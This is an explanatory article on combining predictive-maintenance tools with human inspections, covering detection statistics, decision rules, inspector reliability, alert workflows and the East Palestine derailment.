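# Combining automated fault prediction with manual inspection: how the human checks are designed and tested

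## What fault-prediction tools and manual inspections do

A fault-prediction tool is software that uses data from sensors or maintenance records to indicate that a machine part is failing or will fail. In a manual inspection, a person checks the part by eye or with instruments, and sometimes takes it apart. Many operators of pumps, aircraft, power stations and railways use both methods to decide when to repair or replace something.

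### When to repair

The simplest policy is to wait until the machine breaks. *Maintenance Approaches*, a 2021 guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, lists this as reactive maintenance. It costs nothing until the breakdown, and it may be the right policy for a cheap part that nobody depends on. But a failed part can damage the parts around it, and repairs at night or at the weekend mean paying overtime.

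Preventive, or scheduled, maintenance happens at set intervals of calendar time or running hours. PNNL gives the example of a driver who changes the engine oil every 3,000 to 5,000 miles, regardless of the oil's condition. Scheduled work prevents many failures, but some of it is unnecessary, and a technician who opens a healthy machine can damage it.

In condition-based maintenance, someone measures the state of a part and acts on the measurement. For example, a driver could send oil samples to a laboratory and change the oil only when the results showed it was needed, which might be every 10,000 miles. The analysis would cost too much for a car, but it can make sense for a large compressor that holds gallons of oil.

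Prediction adds a forecast of failure to knowledge of a part's current condition. The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (2022) separates the overall strategy of knowing the condition of parts from the technique of predicting their failure. Some sources don't separate the two. PNNL counts oil analysis as predictive, and *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) treats "predictive" and "condition-based" as one category. The difference matters when judging a tool, because it is much easier to establish that a bearing is worn than to say when it will fail.

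Most sites mix these policies. According to PNNL's benchmarks, an industrial maintenance programme is typically 40 to 60% reactive work, 30 to 50% preventive work, and 10 to 15% predictive work.

### From vibration to alert

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn on balls or rollers held between two metal rings. If a pit forms in the outer ring, each ball that passes over it strikes the edge, at a rate that depends on the bearing's geometry and speed. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of three bearings of the same type that a Chinese laboratory had run to failure under heavy load. The bearings lasted between two and three hours, and the outer ring failed in all three. At the test speed of 2,100 revolutions per minute, the balls would strike a pit in the outer ring about 108 times a second.

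An accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, recorded 1.28 seconds of signal (32,768 numbers) every minute. Most of that signal is the ordinary vibration of a healthy machine, so Ksoulos and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each bearing's first recording, when they assumed the bearing was healthy. They then removed the part of every later recording that the model could account for.

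They computed two features from the remainder, each a single number that summarises a recording. One was the height of the peak near 108 strikes a second, and the other was the spread of the middle half of the values. They then combined the two into one condition score using a weighted sum. Other methods use other features. *CARLE* (2025), also a bearing method, includes kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outlying values are and so picks up sudden impacts.

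The last step is to set the threshold. Ksoulos and colleagues treated the scores from the first 20 minutes as healthy and set the threshold at the mean of those scores plus three standard deviations. The software reports a fault the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

If healthy scores follow a bell curve, about one in 740 will exceed such a threshold by chance. At one reading a minute, that is about two false alerts a day for every machine, if the readings are independent. A higher threshold would reduce these false alerts but delay the correct ones, which would shorten the lead time. Lead time is the time between a correct alert and the failure it warns of. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses this in the prognostics part of *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025). Operators normally set alert limits below the level at which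 the machine must shut down, and typically choose the gap according to how long maintenance takes to arrange.

The bearing example follows a standard pattern. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) divides the processing into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advice generation. The first three blocks should also mark their output as good, bad or undetermined. The standard does not cover how errors in one block carry through to the next, so a tool can conform to it and still give poor advice.

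### Anomaly, diagnosis and remaining life

A score above a threshold indicates an anomaly, meaning a departure from the machine's usual readings. The machine may not have a fault, and if it does, the score does not identify it. Azeta, Omeche and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and robotics in predictive maintenance* that methods which learn without labelled examples suit detecting anomalies, since most plants have few recorded faults to learn from.

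A diagnosis identifies the fault and its cause. In the diagnostics part of ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the first step is to check that the sensor or monitoring system has not malfunctioned. The diagnostician then gathers the machine's history and forms hypotheses, one of which must always be that there is no fault. The diagnostician then tests these hypotheses, and inspection is one of the tests ISO lists.

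In the bearing study, Ksoulos and colleagues could look for 108 strikes a second because they already knew which ring had failed. They also chose the frequency band to analyse for each bearing, including the test bearing, using a recording from near the end of its life, which nobody monitoring a working machine would have.

The third possible output is the remaining useful life, which ISO defines as the time left before the system's health falls below a set failure threshold. Ksoulos and colleagues trained their model on two of the bearings and had it estimate the remaining life of the third every ten minutes. The estimates tended to be too low from minute 10 to minute 80, then were more accurate from minute 80 to the end, at about two hours. This fits *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025), which describes remaining-life prediction as generally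 unreliable, and arguably unnecessary, while a bearing is still healthy.

The model classified the test bearing as in its "degradation" state from about minute 10, although the method treats the first 20 minutes of a bearing's life as healthy. The bearing may really have started to wear early, or the alarm may have been premature. The vibration record alone isn't enough to tell which.

Jamshidi and colleagues explain that some tools estimate the probability that a machine will fail within a fixed period, such as the next 30 days, instead of predicting a failure date. This may be more useful to a planner who only has to decide whether work on a pump can wait until the next shutdown.

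### What each check can find

A sensor measures only certain quantities, and only on the part it is attached to. An accelerometer on a bearing housing cannot detect a dripping flange, a frayed cable or a missing guard. A person on an inspection round can notice all of these without deciding beforehand what to look for. Operators look, listen, smell and touch on their rounds. They lay the back of a hand on a casing to judge its temperature, and hold a mirror near pipework to find small steam leaks. ISO counts both routine monitoring and "human perception" as ordinary triggers for a diagnosis.

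There is less research than one might expect on how well people carry out manual inspections. Passi, Pakarinen and Liinasuo (2024), in *Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Practices in the Operating Finnish Nuclear Power Plants*, found no earlier research on how field operators at nuclear plants carry out their visual rounds, although the plants rely on those rounds for safety.

Machines can also now find more of the things that once only a person could find. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes inspection robots and drones that use models to interpret images and text. They plan their own routes through substations and chemical plants, read meters, and check for leaks and abnormal noises. They can still find only what their cameras and microphones pick up, and they cannot take a gearbox apart.

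Sensors can detect faults that develop between inspections. An inspector who visits once a week sees the machine for only a few minutes, and some faults develop in less than a week. Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* cites a case from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, in which sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that "may have failed within a few hours". The Army commander responsible thought the warning might have saved two lives. Nobody can know whether it did, but no practical inspection interval would reliably catch a fault that develops that quickly.

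### Why the advice is to keep both

A US Department of Energy tip sheet on pumps suggests a programme of preventive and predictive actions and periodic efficiency tests. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a "hybrid" strategy that pairs predictions with routine inspections, but they note that it is complex to set up and needs advanced analytics.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, recommends one of three options for each preventive maintenance task, according to EPRI Journal's *EPRI Quick Guides Drive Smarter Maintenance in Nuclear Plants*: replace it completely with continuous monitoring, combine it with monitoring and consider longer intervals between inspections, or leave it unchanged. EPRI expects a limited number of tasks to still need a human inspector, for example to find a cracked weld that dates from manufacture. Official and research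 bodies therefore advise keeping only the inspections that cover something the sensors do not.

False alerts give practitioners a more immediate reason for manual checks. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a German car maker's chassis plant where the new tool produced many warnings without a real cause. The plant operator had to inspect the equipment after each one, so operators pooled the warnings and decided which were urgent. The tool increased the inspection work, at least during the test phase. Drawing on a second case, at a pump manufacturer, Herrmann describes a workflow in which a check can start from a fault suspected either through sensor data or by the operator watching the plant.

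Newer AI systems have not yet changed this division of labour much. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports a live trial in which an AI system summarised work orders and condition data for maintenance staff, but its recommendations triggered no automatic action.

### Measuring a check: 1,000 pumps

All of this assumes that each check is fairly good at finding faults, which takes more than one number to measure. Suppose a company runs a fault-prediction tool on all 1,000 of its pumps, 20 of which are failing. The base rate, the share of all items that are faulty at a given time, is 2%.

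The tool detects 80% of faulty items (its sensitivity), so it flags 16 of the 20 failing pumps and misses four. It passes 95% of healthy items (its specificity), so it passes 931 of the 980 healthy pumps and flags the other 49.

| | Failing | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real faults. Here it is 16 out of 65, or about one in four. A technician sent to all 65 flagged pumps would find nothing wrong at 49 of them, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity both look respectable.

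The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. There are 49 healthy pumps for every failing one, so even a 5% error rate among the healthy pumps produces more alerts than the failing pumps can. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 100 of the 1,000 pumps were failing, about two out of three alerts from the same tool would be correct, but if only two pumps were failing, about one in 32 would be. A supplier's precision figure from a fleet of worn-out pumps is therefore a poor guide to the tool's precision on a new fleet.

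Overall accuracy, the share of all pumps that the tool classifies correctly, is even less informative. It is 94.7% for this tool, but would be 98% for a tool that never raised an alert.

The same measures apply to inspectors, who also miss some failing pumps and condemn some healthy ones. Sending an inspector to the 65 flagged pumps therefore does not guarantee that all 16 real faults will be found. The four failing pumps among the 935 unflagged ones are even harder to find, because the tool gives inspectors no reason to look at them. Inspectors will find them in time only if they also keep checking pumps that appear healthy, of which about one in 234 is failing.

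Operators rarely have a table like the one above for their own machines. In *Military Readiness* (2022), GAO auditors found that the US military services could give examples of success with predictive maintenance but generally lacked metrics to evaluate its results. The Navy has since adopted specific, quantifiable metrics, but in January 2026 GAO still listed as open its recommendations that the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force do the same. PNNL says that a well-run predictive programme will "all but eliminate" catastrophic equipment failures, a strong claim given how seldom large users have measured the results. Anyone who adds a tool to an inspection programme still faces the questions of whether the combination finds more faults than either check would alone, and how to tell if nobody opens the 935 pumps that the tool passed.

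## What is gained and lost by combining two imperfect checks

Suppose the company with 1,000 pumps also employs an inspector. The tool and the inspector will disagree about some pumps, so the company needs a rule for deciding which ones to repair. It can repair a pump when either check flags it, or only when both do. The first rule finds more faults than either check alone, and the second finds fewer.

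Much of the theory comes from medicine, because doctors face the same choice when a patient has two test results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for the two rules, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

### The two rules

The tool has sensitivity s1 and specificity c1, and the inspector has sensitivity s2 and specificity c2. We assume for now that their errors are independent. The inspector is then as likely to miss a failing pump that the tool caught as one that the tool missed, and as likely to raise a false alarm on a healthy pump that the tool flagged as on one that the tool cleared.

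If either check can trigger a repair, a fault escapes only when both checks miss it. A healthy pump is left alone only when both checks pass it. So:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s1) × (1 − s2)

specificity = c1 × c2

If both checks must agree before anyone repairs the pump, the formulas swap places:

sensitivity = s1 × s2

specificity = 1 − (1 − c1) × (1 − c2)

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive these formulas and show that each rule trades sensitivity against specificity. The either-check rule is at least as sensitive as the more sensitive check, but no more specific than the less specific one. The both-checks rule is at least as specific as the more specific check, but no more sensitive than the less sensitive one.

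The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. We assume the inspector has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The table shows how each policy would classify the 20 failing pumps and the 980 healthy ones.

| Policy | Inspections | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the tool alone | 0 | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| Act on the inspector alone | 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
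| Act if either condemns the pump | 935 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 68 |
| Act only if both condemn it | 65 | 11.2 | 8.8 | 1 |

Inspecting every pump and acting on either check finds about 19 of the 20 faults but also produces about 68 false alarms. The company can skip the 65 flagged pumps, which it will repair anyway, and get the same result from 935 inspections. That is still a lot of work for 2.8 extra faults, or one for every 334 pumps inspected.

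The both-checks rule needs only 65 inspections, because a pump that the tool didn't flag can't fail both checks. The rule almost eliminates false alarms, raising precision from about 25% to 92%. But the company finds only about 11 faults, compared with 16 if it repaired every flagged pump. The inspector never sees the four failing pumps that the tool missed, and wrongly clears about five of the 16 that it flagged.

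Having a human confirm every alert is a good way to cut false alarms, but it loses some faults that the tool found and cannot recover any that the tool missed. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same limit in medical testing, where a patient wrongly cleared by the first test never gets the second, however sensitive it is.

One remedy is to lower the tool's alert threshold, since the inspector will reject most of the extra false alerts. Suppose the lower threshold raises the tool's sensitivity to 95% and cuts its specificity to 80%. The inspector then visits 215 pumps and confirms about 13 faults, up from 11, with about four false alarms. No threshold can raise the number of confirmed faults above 14, the number the inspector would find by visiting every pump.

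### How reliable inspectors are

The 70% in the example is close to the rate measured in one aviation task. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes an experiment in which 12 inspectors from four US airlines each spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and some test panels. In one task, 11 of them checked 98 tie-clips, small fittings inside the top of the fuselage. Eddy-current testing, which detects cracks by the way they disturb currents induced in the metal, had shown that 24 of the clips were cracked. Each inspector found between 12 and 21 of these. On average, they found 70% of the cracked clips and condemned 4% of the sound ones.

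Doing well on the tie-clips did not predict doing well elsewhere. One inspector found only 22 of 117 cracks in the test panels, yet was among the best at finding flaws on the aircraft itself. The researchers suspected that the cracks in the panels did not look the way this inspector expected.

They also watched videos of the panel inspections to see where errors arose. An inspector can fail to notice a mark, or can notice it and wrongly judge it harmless. Most inspectors missed more cracks by failing to notice marks, locating only 44 to 69% of them. On the aircraft, all 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. Some may have stopped looking once they had found the break. At least one moved on deliberately, reasoning that mechanics would have to repair the whole frame anyway.

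Results have varied more among bridge inspectors. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, built a mock bridge at Purdue University from steel pieces with known cracks. Thirty trained inspectors examined the painted pieces at close range from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. They found an average of 65% of the 70 cracks, with individual results ranging from 31% to 86%. The chance of detection was 50% for a one-inch crack and reached 90% only at 5.5 inches.

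The inspectors also made an average of 90 false calls each, so only about one report in three was correct. The researchers counted a "possible" crack as a false call if there was nothing there, because somebody would have to pay for the follow-up test. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks, and more experienced inspectors did no better than the rest.

The share of cracks that inspectors found depended heavily on the conditions. When 11 of the inspectors looked at the mock bridge from the ground, they found 4% of the cracks, and the steelwork hid some of the others. The same number of inspectors examined unpainted weathering steel at close range and found 11%. Rust had gradually covered the cracks in that steel, which would happen less on a real bridge, where traffic keeps opening and closing them.

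The lowest detection rate for a close-range inspection comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001). In one of its trials, 44 state inspectors had up to two hours and a lift to examine part of a bridge in service. Seven of the 174 weld areas had marks that looked like cracks. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one of these marks and did so 12 times, or 3.9%.

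The 3.9% figure measures how often inspectors reported a suspicious mark, and it may be a poor guide to how often they would report a real crack. After the trial, investigators examined the seven marks with dye and magnetic particles, got no response from any of them, and concluded that they were probably not cracks. The result for loose bolts is more reliable. Three connections had bolts whose nuts stood at least 4 mm clear of the plate, and inspectors reported these 24% of the time.

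Part of the explanation is that many inspectors didn't look. Observers recorded that 42% examined none of the welds on the brackets that carry utility lines. Inspectors who found a loose bolt averaged 78 minutes on the task, against 43 minutes for those who reported no defects. The Federal Highway Administration's findings don't show that the extra time caused the better results, since careful people may also work more slowly.

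A sensitivity of 70% is therefore realistic for an inspector doing a well-defined task at close range, but optimistic for a general look round. At 24%, the inspector would find only about one of the four faults the tool missed. If the inspector had to confirm every alert, the company would find about four of the 20 faults.

### When both checks miss the same faults

The formulas above assume independent errors, but real errors tend to overlap. Suppose the inspector still finds 70% of all faults but misses 60% of those the tool misses. Then 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of faults escape both checks, and the sensitivity of the either-check rule falls from 94% to 88%. Of the four faults the tool missed, the inspector recovers 1.6 instead of 2.8.

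If the inspector missed all four faults the tool missed, the either-check rule would find 80% of faults, the same as the tool alone, and the 935 inspections would add only false alarms. If the inspector found all four, the rule would catch every fault. Both cases are possible with an inspector who finds 70% of faults overall, so knowing the accuracy of each check is not enough to work out the accuracy of the pair.

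Overlap increases the number of faults confirmed under the both-checks rule. An inspector who misses more of the faults that the tool missed, but still finds 70% overall, must find more of the ones that the tool caught. In the example, the inspector now confirms 12.4 faults instead of 11.2. A study of a disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, accounts for the effects on both the both-checks and either-check rules with one extra term, the covariance, which measures how much the two test results vary together among infected animals. In the pump example, the covariance is 0.06. Adding it raises the both-checks sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.62, and subtracting it lowers the either-check sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.88.

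False alarms can overlap as well. A harmless rattle in a healthy pump may trigger the tool and also worry the inspector. If the inspector condemned 20% of the healthy pumps that the tool flagged, confirming every alert would leave about ten false alarms instead of one. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) state in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that, in general, overlap reduces the sensitivity of the either-check rule and the specificity of the both-checks rule, which are the reasons for choosing those rules.

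### Why errors overlap

The main reason is that some faults are hard for everyone to find. In the Purdue trial, all 30 inspectors missed the same three of the 70 cracks, one of which was 3.25 inches long. Yet 23 inspectors found the smallest crack, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole. If every crack had been equally hard to find and the inspectors' errors had been independent, the chance of all 30 missing any particular crack would have been far below one in a trillion.

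Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks and showed them to five inspectors twice, about a week apart. They estimated how deep a crack had to be for an inspector to just detect it, and how much that depth varied. The standard deviation was about 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) between cracks, about 4 between inspectors, and about 2 between one inspector's repeated looks at the same crack.

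Those estimates imply that a second opinion adds little on this task. If one inspector has a 50% chance of finding a crack of a given depth, adding a second inspector would raise the chance that at least one of them finds it to 75% if their errors were independent. With the variation that Xia and colleagues estimated, a second inspector raises it to only about 57%, and a second look by the same inspector raises it to about 53%. The study was small, and two of the five inspectors were beginners, so the exact figures are uncertain.

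A tight crack shows up in an X-ray when it lines up with the beam, but turning it by a few degrees can make it vanish from the image, and then no inspector can find it there, however attentive. If an inspector misses a visible crack because of a lapse in concentration, a second inspector may well catch it. The video evidence from the 737 panels suggests that many misses in ordinary visual work come from incomplete searching, so a second inspector may be more useful there than on an X-ray image.

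The choice of second inspector may also matter. In its summary of the bridge trials, the Federal Highway Administration noted that inspectors who found small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to find them on others, and that the same was true of those who noticed large distortions. Pairing one of each should catch a wider range of defects than pairing two of the same type, though the agency did not test this.

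A check that relies on a different physical effect avoids the problem more directly. On the 737 panels, part of each crack lay under a rivet head, where nobody could see it. Eleven of the 12 inspectors reached a 90% chance of seeing a crack at lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches, and the twelfth reached it at 0.91 inches. In an earlier experiment with the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection reached 90% at about 0.1 inches.

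An inspector who listens to a pump bearing depends on the same vibration as the tool's accelerometer, so if a pit is too small for one to detect, the other will probably miss it too. An oil sample might still contain metal particles from that pit. The share of defects a machine can detect varies by industry, and for railway tracks it is disputed.

Methods that rely on different physics can still miss the same fault if it is hard to reach. One crack in the 737 ran along a stiffener and partly behind a fixture. Only five of the 12 inspectors reported it, although their instructions described cracks at that spot. The researchers thought that X-rays or eddy currents would almost certainly miss it too unless someone took the stiffener apart. People can also cause shared errors, for example when an inspector has seen the tool's results and checks the pumps it passed less carefully.

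### Which rule to use

The choice depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* gives the example of a campaign to eradicate an animal disease, where missing one infected animal does serious harm and it makes sense to test in a way that raises sensitivity. But false alarms must also count against a checker. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who faced no penalty for them could catch every error by rejecting everything.

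For the pumps, suppose an inspection costs $100 and an unnecessary repair costs $2,000. A missed fault costs whatever the company loses by letting the pump fail instead of repairing it in time.

A company that repairs every flagged pump without inspecting it would avoid 48 unnecessary repairs if it confirmed each alert first. After paying for 65 inspections, it would save about $89,500, but it would also miss 4.8 more faults. Confirmation is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fault costs less than about $19,000.

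The company could instead keep repairing every flagged pump and send the inspector to the 935 unflagged ones. The inspections and 19 or so extra unnecessary repairs would cost about $131,000, and the company would find 2.8 more faults. This pays only if a missed fault costs more than about $47,000. If the cost of a missed fault falls between the two figures, the cheapest policy is to repair every flagged pump without any inspections. Fanshawe and colleagues report that adding a test in medicine can similarly make the overall result worse.

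These limits change if the inspector and the tool tend to miss the same faults. If the inspector misses 60% of the faults that the tool misses, the 935 inspections find only 1.6 more faults, and a missed fault has to cost about $82,000 for the inspections to pay for themselves. A company that assumed the two made errors independently would overestimate the value of its inspections.

One intermediate policy is to use the second test only when the first gives an unclear result, a rule that Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the extreme". The company could repair the pumps with very high condition scores, leave those with very low scores, and inspect the ones near the threshold. This saves work, but the company would still miss any fault that produces a very low score.

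Different pumps can have different rules. If a spare takes over automatically when a pump fails, a missed fault may cost little more than the repair, so it makes sense to confirm each alert before acting on it. If a failure would flood a mine or stop a whole plant, the company should act when either check finds a fault, and choose an inspection method that can find faults the tool cannot.

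## How an alert becomes a maintenance decision

A rule such as "repair the pump if either check finds a fault" works only if somebody reads the alert, sends an inspector and orders the parts before the pump fails. People carry out most of these steps, and an alert can get lost at any of them.

### From reading to recorded finding

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an alarm usually leads to a work order in process plants. Sensors produce far more recordings than people could study, so analysts write rules for each component, and the monitoring software raises an alarm when a recording breaks one of them. An analyst then examines the signal and, if the fault has developed far enough, writes a note and a work order. Fewer than 20% of the alarms are informative.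 The analysts interviewed for the paper particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors.

The table gives a fuller version for the pump company, assuming an alert comes 14 days before the failure and a new bearing takes seven days to arrive.

| Step | Who decides | On what information | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Software | Sensor status, time of last valid reading | Every reading | Pump joins the manual inspection list |
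| Alert | Software | Condition score and threshold | Every reading | Alert stays open |
| Ranking | Software; planner can reorder | Chance and cost of failure, time left | Day 0 | Alert moves up the list as it ages |
| Desk review | Analyst | Trend, past faults, recent work on the pump | Day 1 | Alert goes to the inspector unreviewed |
| Work order | Planner | Analyst's note, parts, available staff | Day 2 | Supervisor gets a warning |
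| Physical inspection | Inspector | The pump itself | Day 5 | Supervisor must stop the pump or sign for running it |
| Repair or dismissal | Supervisor | Inspection result and alert together | Decision on day 5, repair by day 12 | Spare pump takes over |
| Recorded finding | Technician | Condition of the part after removal | End of the job | Work order stays open |

The company sets these deadlines by working back from the expected failure. If the planner orders the bearing on day 2, it arrives on day 9, which leaves some margin. If the planner waits for the inspection on day 5 before ordering, the bearing arrives on day 12, and any further delay could make it too late.

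An alert that nobody handles goes to another person instead of lapsing. This keeps alerts from being missed when an analyst is busy or absent, but it can also pass excess work to the next person. If each review takes 15 minutes, the 65 alerts in the example need about 16 hours, so one analyst cannot clear them in a day. The inspector would then receive many of them unreviewed, including some caused by a broken cable.

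The technician's final record needs to describe the part's condition. A note that the technician replaced a bearing does not show whether the alert was right, because the old bearing may have been healthy.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a missed fault costs $20,000, and keep the earlier figures: an inspection costs $100, an unnecessary repair costs $2,000, and the inspector finds 70% of faults and condemns 2% of healthy pumps. If a pump has a probability p of failing, the expected cost of each option is:

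leave it alone: 20,000 × p

inspect it, and repair it if the inspector condemns it: 100 + 0.3 × 20,000 × p + 0.02 × 2,000 × (1 − p)

repair it without inspecting: 2,000 × (1 − p)

Leaving the pump alone is cheapest when p is below about 1%, inspecting it is cheapest between 1% and 23%, and repairing it straight away is cheapest above 23%. For a pump whose failure would cost $100,000, the limits drop to about 0.2% and 6%. A single threshold for the whole fleet will therefore be wrong for many pumps.

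These limits are probabilities, so a condition score can't be compared with them directly. The company can convert scores to probabilities from its own records, by working out what fraction of the pumps that reached a given score turned out to be failing. Until it has recorded enough findings to do that, its thresholds are partly guesswork.

If the inspector can make only 40 visits a week, the company should start with the visits that save the most money, which are not always to the pumps most likely to fail. Inspecting a pump with a 5% chance of a $100,000 failure saves about $3,400 on average, while inspecting one with a 20% chance of a $10,000 failure saves about $1,300.

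If a company raises the threshold until the number of alerts fits the rota, it hides the staff shortage. If the next pump on the list has a 5% chance of a $20,000 failure, a visit would still save about $560 on average, so it would be worth paying for overtime.

### When the data stop

A pump that sends no data is more likely to be failing than one the tool has passed. Without a reading, its chance of failing is the base rate of 2%, compared with about 0.4% for a passed pump. If a missed fault costs $20,000, the threshold for an inspection is a 1% chance of failing, so only the pump that sends no data meets it.

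The real figure for silent pumps may be higher than 2%, because the heat or vibration from a fault can also damage a sensor or its cable.

Suppose the sensors on 50 of the 1,000 pumps stop working and the software counts those pumps as healthy. It can then find faults only in the other 950, so its sensitivity across the fleet falls from 80% to about 76%. The list of alerts would get only slightly shorter, so nobody would notice the problem from the list.

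The software needs a separate result for "no valid reading", and a healthy result needs an expiry date. When a healthy result expires, the system should create a manual task with a deadline. The technician who goes to fix the sensor should also check the pump.

### Who acts, and who can overrule

Workflow designs differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds to an alert. When an inspector has to confirm every alert, ignoring one leaves a failing pump running.

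An inspector who works independently of the tool will still reach that pump eventually, though perhaps too late. This design depends on the inspector forming a judgement before seeing the tool's result.

A company can use the tool more cautiously by letting it change only the order of inspections. Suppose the inspector visits all 1,000 pumps over 20 weeks, at 50 a week. If the 65 flagged pumps go first, the inspector reaches all of them within two weeks. The unflagged pumps wait less than five days longer on average than they would in a random order. The company saves no inspections, but it loses little if the tool predicts faults poorly.

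The "believe the extreme" rule saves more work because a person sees only the uncertain cases. The company can use the limits of 1% and 23% to decide which cases are uncertain.

The tool can also act by itself unless somebody overrules it. This makes sense when delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, such as switching to a spare pump. It makes less sense for repairs, since the 49 unnecessary repairs in the example would cost $98,000 if nobody overruled the tool.

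Staff at the German car plant Herrmann studied disagreed about which design they wanted. Some, who expected nearly every warning to be real, wanted the software to find a time slot, assign staff and order parts, with a supervisor approving each step. Herrmann warns that the supervisor's job could become monotonous and encourage too much trust in the software. Plant operators added that a supervisor responsible for a whole series of workstations would not know the individual machines well enough.

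In Herrmann's other case, a pump manufacturer's customer service team of technicians and data analysts did not assume that an unusual reading meant a fault. Depending on how sure they were, they could start a repair, only prepare for it, or reject it. When they understood why the machine-learning model had flagged a pump, they added an explicit rule to their older software, so the next alarm of that kind would come with a reason people could read.

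The car plant's managers and operators also disagreed about who could adjust the warnings. Middle managers proposed limiting this to a few "key users", because they feared that employees would change the thresholds to give themselves less maintenance work. Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines. They preferred to try changes themselves and have a team of operators, foremen and specialist workshops decide which to keep, if necessary by checking them against past cases.

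Herrmann favours the operators' approach, though it risks informal decisions that nobody else can follow. The evidence for it is thin, since the car plant study relies on company documents and four in-depth interviews and did not compare how many faults each arrangement would find. The managers' fear applies only to dismissing alerts and loosening thresholds, so a company could require a second person's agreement for those changes and let anyone request an inspection or make an alert more urgent. In either case the reason has to be recorded because, as Herrmann points out, a service team must be able to understand why an operator overrode an alarm.

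### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Eleven of them were carrying toxic chemicals. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railway safety, investigated the accident separately from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). FRA's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) gives the probable cause as a failed roller bearing on the 23rd car.

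Sensors had picked up the fault. Over about 30 miles, the train passed three hot-box detectors, trackside devices that measure the temperature of wheel bearings. The first reading was 38°F above the air temperature, according to *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*, a WHYY news article on the NTSB's preliminary report. The NTSB put the second reading, 11 miles later, at 103°F above the air temperature, and the third, after another 19 miles, at 253°F above.

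Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170°F above the air temperature, or at least 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the same axle. If a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature, they had to remove the car from the train. At 103°F above the air temperature, the bearing was below all of these limits.

The second detector sent a low-priority alert to the railway's review desk. The NTSB concluded in its final report that this alert did not reflect the bearing's true condition. The crew received no alert until the third detector set off an alarm to stop the train. By the time they got out to look at the bearing, there was fire and smoke.

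The railway was using two of the designs described above. A very hot bearing triggered an automatic order to the crew, while an analyst had to assess a moderately hot one. FRA found that the desk's staffing and its procedures for using detector data and passing it to crews may have contributed to the accident. A train moving at 50 miles an hour covers 19 miles in 23 minutes, which left an analyst little time to notice the alert, judge it and reach the crew.

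The thresholds also didn't account for how fast the bearing was heating up. It gained 65°F in the 11 miles between the first two detectors, or about 6°F a mile. At that rate it would have reached roughly 217°F by the third detector, which is above the limit for removing the car. A rule based on the trend could have stopped the train 19 miles earlier. That is clear in hindsight, but we can't tell from one accident how many healthy bearings would set off the same rule. A railway could find out by running the rule on its stored detector readings.

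There were no data between the second and third detectors. This gap would have mattered less for a slowly wearing pump, but the bearing could go from warm to burning in half an hour, so the last reading was out of date long before the next one arrived.

### Language-model assistants

Several research groups have tried to use large language models to reduce the work of reviewing alerts. Löwenmark and colleagues built MindRAG, an assistant that searches a plant's past notes, work orders and sensor recordings for cases similar to a new alarm. An analyst can ask it, for example, which bearing faults have worsened most since last week, instead of looking through hundreds of recordings.

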